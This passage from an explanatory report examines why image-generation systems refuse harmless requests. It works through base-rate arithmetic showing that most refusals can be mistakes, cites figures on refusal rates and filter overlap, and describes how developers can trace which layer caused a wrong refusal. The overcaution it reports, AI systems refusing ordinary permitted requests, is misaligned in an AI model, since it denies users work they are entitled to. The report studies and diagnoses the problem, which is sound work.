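Refusals also depend on the subject. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 generators in March 2026 with prompts about celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. All 11 commercial systems refused some requests, though their refusal rates varied widely, and they refused logos least often. These refusals may be intentional, so the study measures how policies differ in practice rather than how often systems refuse by mistake.

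### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Even an accurate check can refuse more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmless requests are much more common. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the check refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 3 per cent of the harmless ones. It then refuses 95 harmful requests and 297 harmless ones, so about 76 per cent of the requests it refuses are harmless.

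In general, the share of refusals that are mistakes is

(1 − h) · f / [ (1 − h) · f + h · c ]

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the system blocks, and f is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The table keeps c at 95 per cent.

| Harmless requests blocked | 5% of requests harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38% | 76% | 97% |
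| 1% | 17% | 51% | 91% |
| 0.3% | 6% | 24% | 76% |

A check isn't necessarily too strict just because a high share of the requests it refuses are harmless. In the original example, the system still accepts 97 per cent of harmless requests, and developers may consider the wrong refusals worthwhile if the harmful pictures it blocks are bad enough.

However, even small error rates affect many people when a large company runs the system. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 4 billion images a week. At the error rates in the example, a system that received 4 billion requests a week would refuse about 119 million harmless ones.

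Using several checks blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones. If a prompt filter and a picture filter each wrongly block 2 per cent of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block nearly 4 per cent. If they usually make the same mistakes, the total stays closer to 2 per cent.

### Finding the layer responsible

A developer can start by checking the system's logs, if they record which component stopped each request. Reviewers then mark the harmless requests in a random sample of refusals and count how many each component stopped. For example, of 1,000 wrong refusals, the chat model might account for 600, the prompt filter for 300 and the picture filter for 100.

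These counts don't show how many requests would succeed if the developer removed a component. If the prompt filter would have blocked 400 of the 600 requests that the chat model declined, at most 200 would succeed if the chat model accepted them all. To find out how many would, the developer has to run the refused requests through the remaining components, which includes generating the pictures internally so that the picture filter can check them.

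OpenAI measured how much two checks in Images 2.0 overlapped in catching rule-breaking pictures. The prompt check caught 529 of 685, but the picture check would have caught all but 60 of those 529 on its own. The same method would work for counting how many harmless requests each check blocks.

The developer can use the same before-and-after comparison as for a generator to test whether preference training caused the chat model's refusals. The picture filter needs a similar test, because changing the generator can make the filter block more pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising for PickScore made pictures of women more sexual. If fine-tuning a generator on PickScore had the same effect, a filter could start blocking pictures for harmless prompts about women. These refusals would appear in the log as filter refusals, although the filter hadn't changed. Running the base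 generator with the same filter would reveal the cause.

Outsiders usually see only that no picture arrived. In a chat app, a written refusal may be the chat model's own decision or a report of a block by a filter. Error messages for programmers sometimes give more detail. A user's forum post, *API Issue*, reproduces an OpenAI error that lists the stage of the block as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the system had blocked a finished picture. Another post, *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, shows Google's code IMAGE_OTHER, which doesn't identify the rule or the check.

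Public documents only partly explain why image systems refuse harmless requests. Hoag and colleagues note that Google describes protections for celebrities at both the prompt and image stages, while only one of the five safety measures in OpenAI's report on DALL-E 3 specifically mentions intellectual property. Researchers can also infer a mechanism from the pattern of refusals, as Cheng and colleagues did for FLUX. But even outsiders who identify the right component usually lack the earlier version they would need to link the refusal to preference training.
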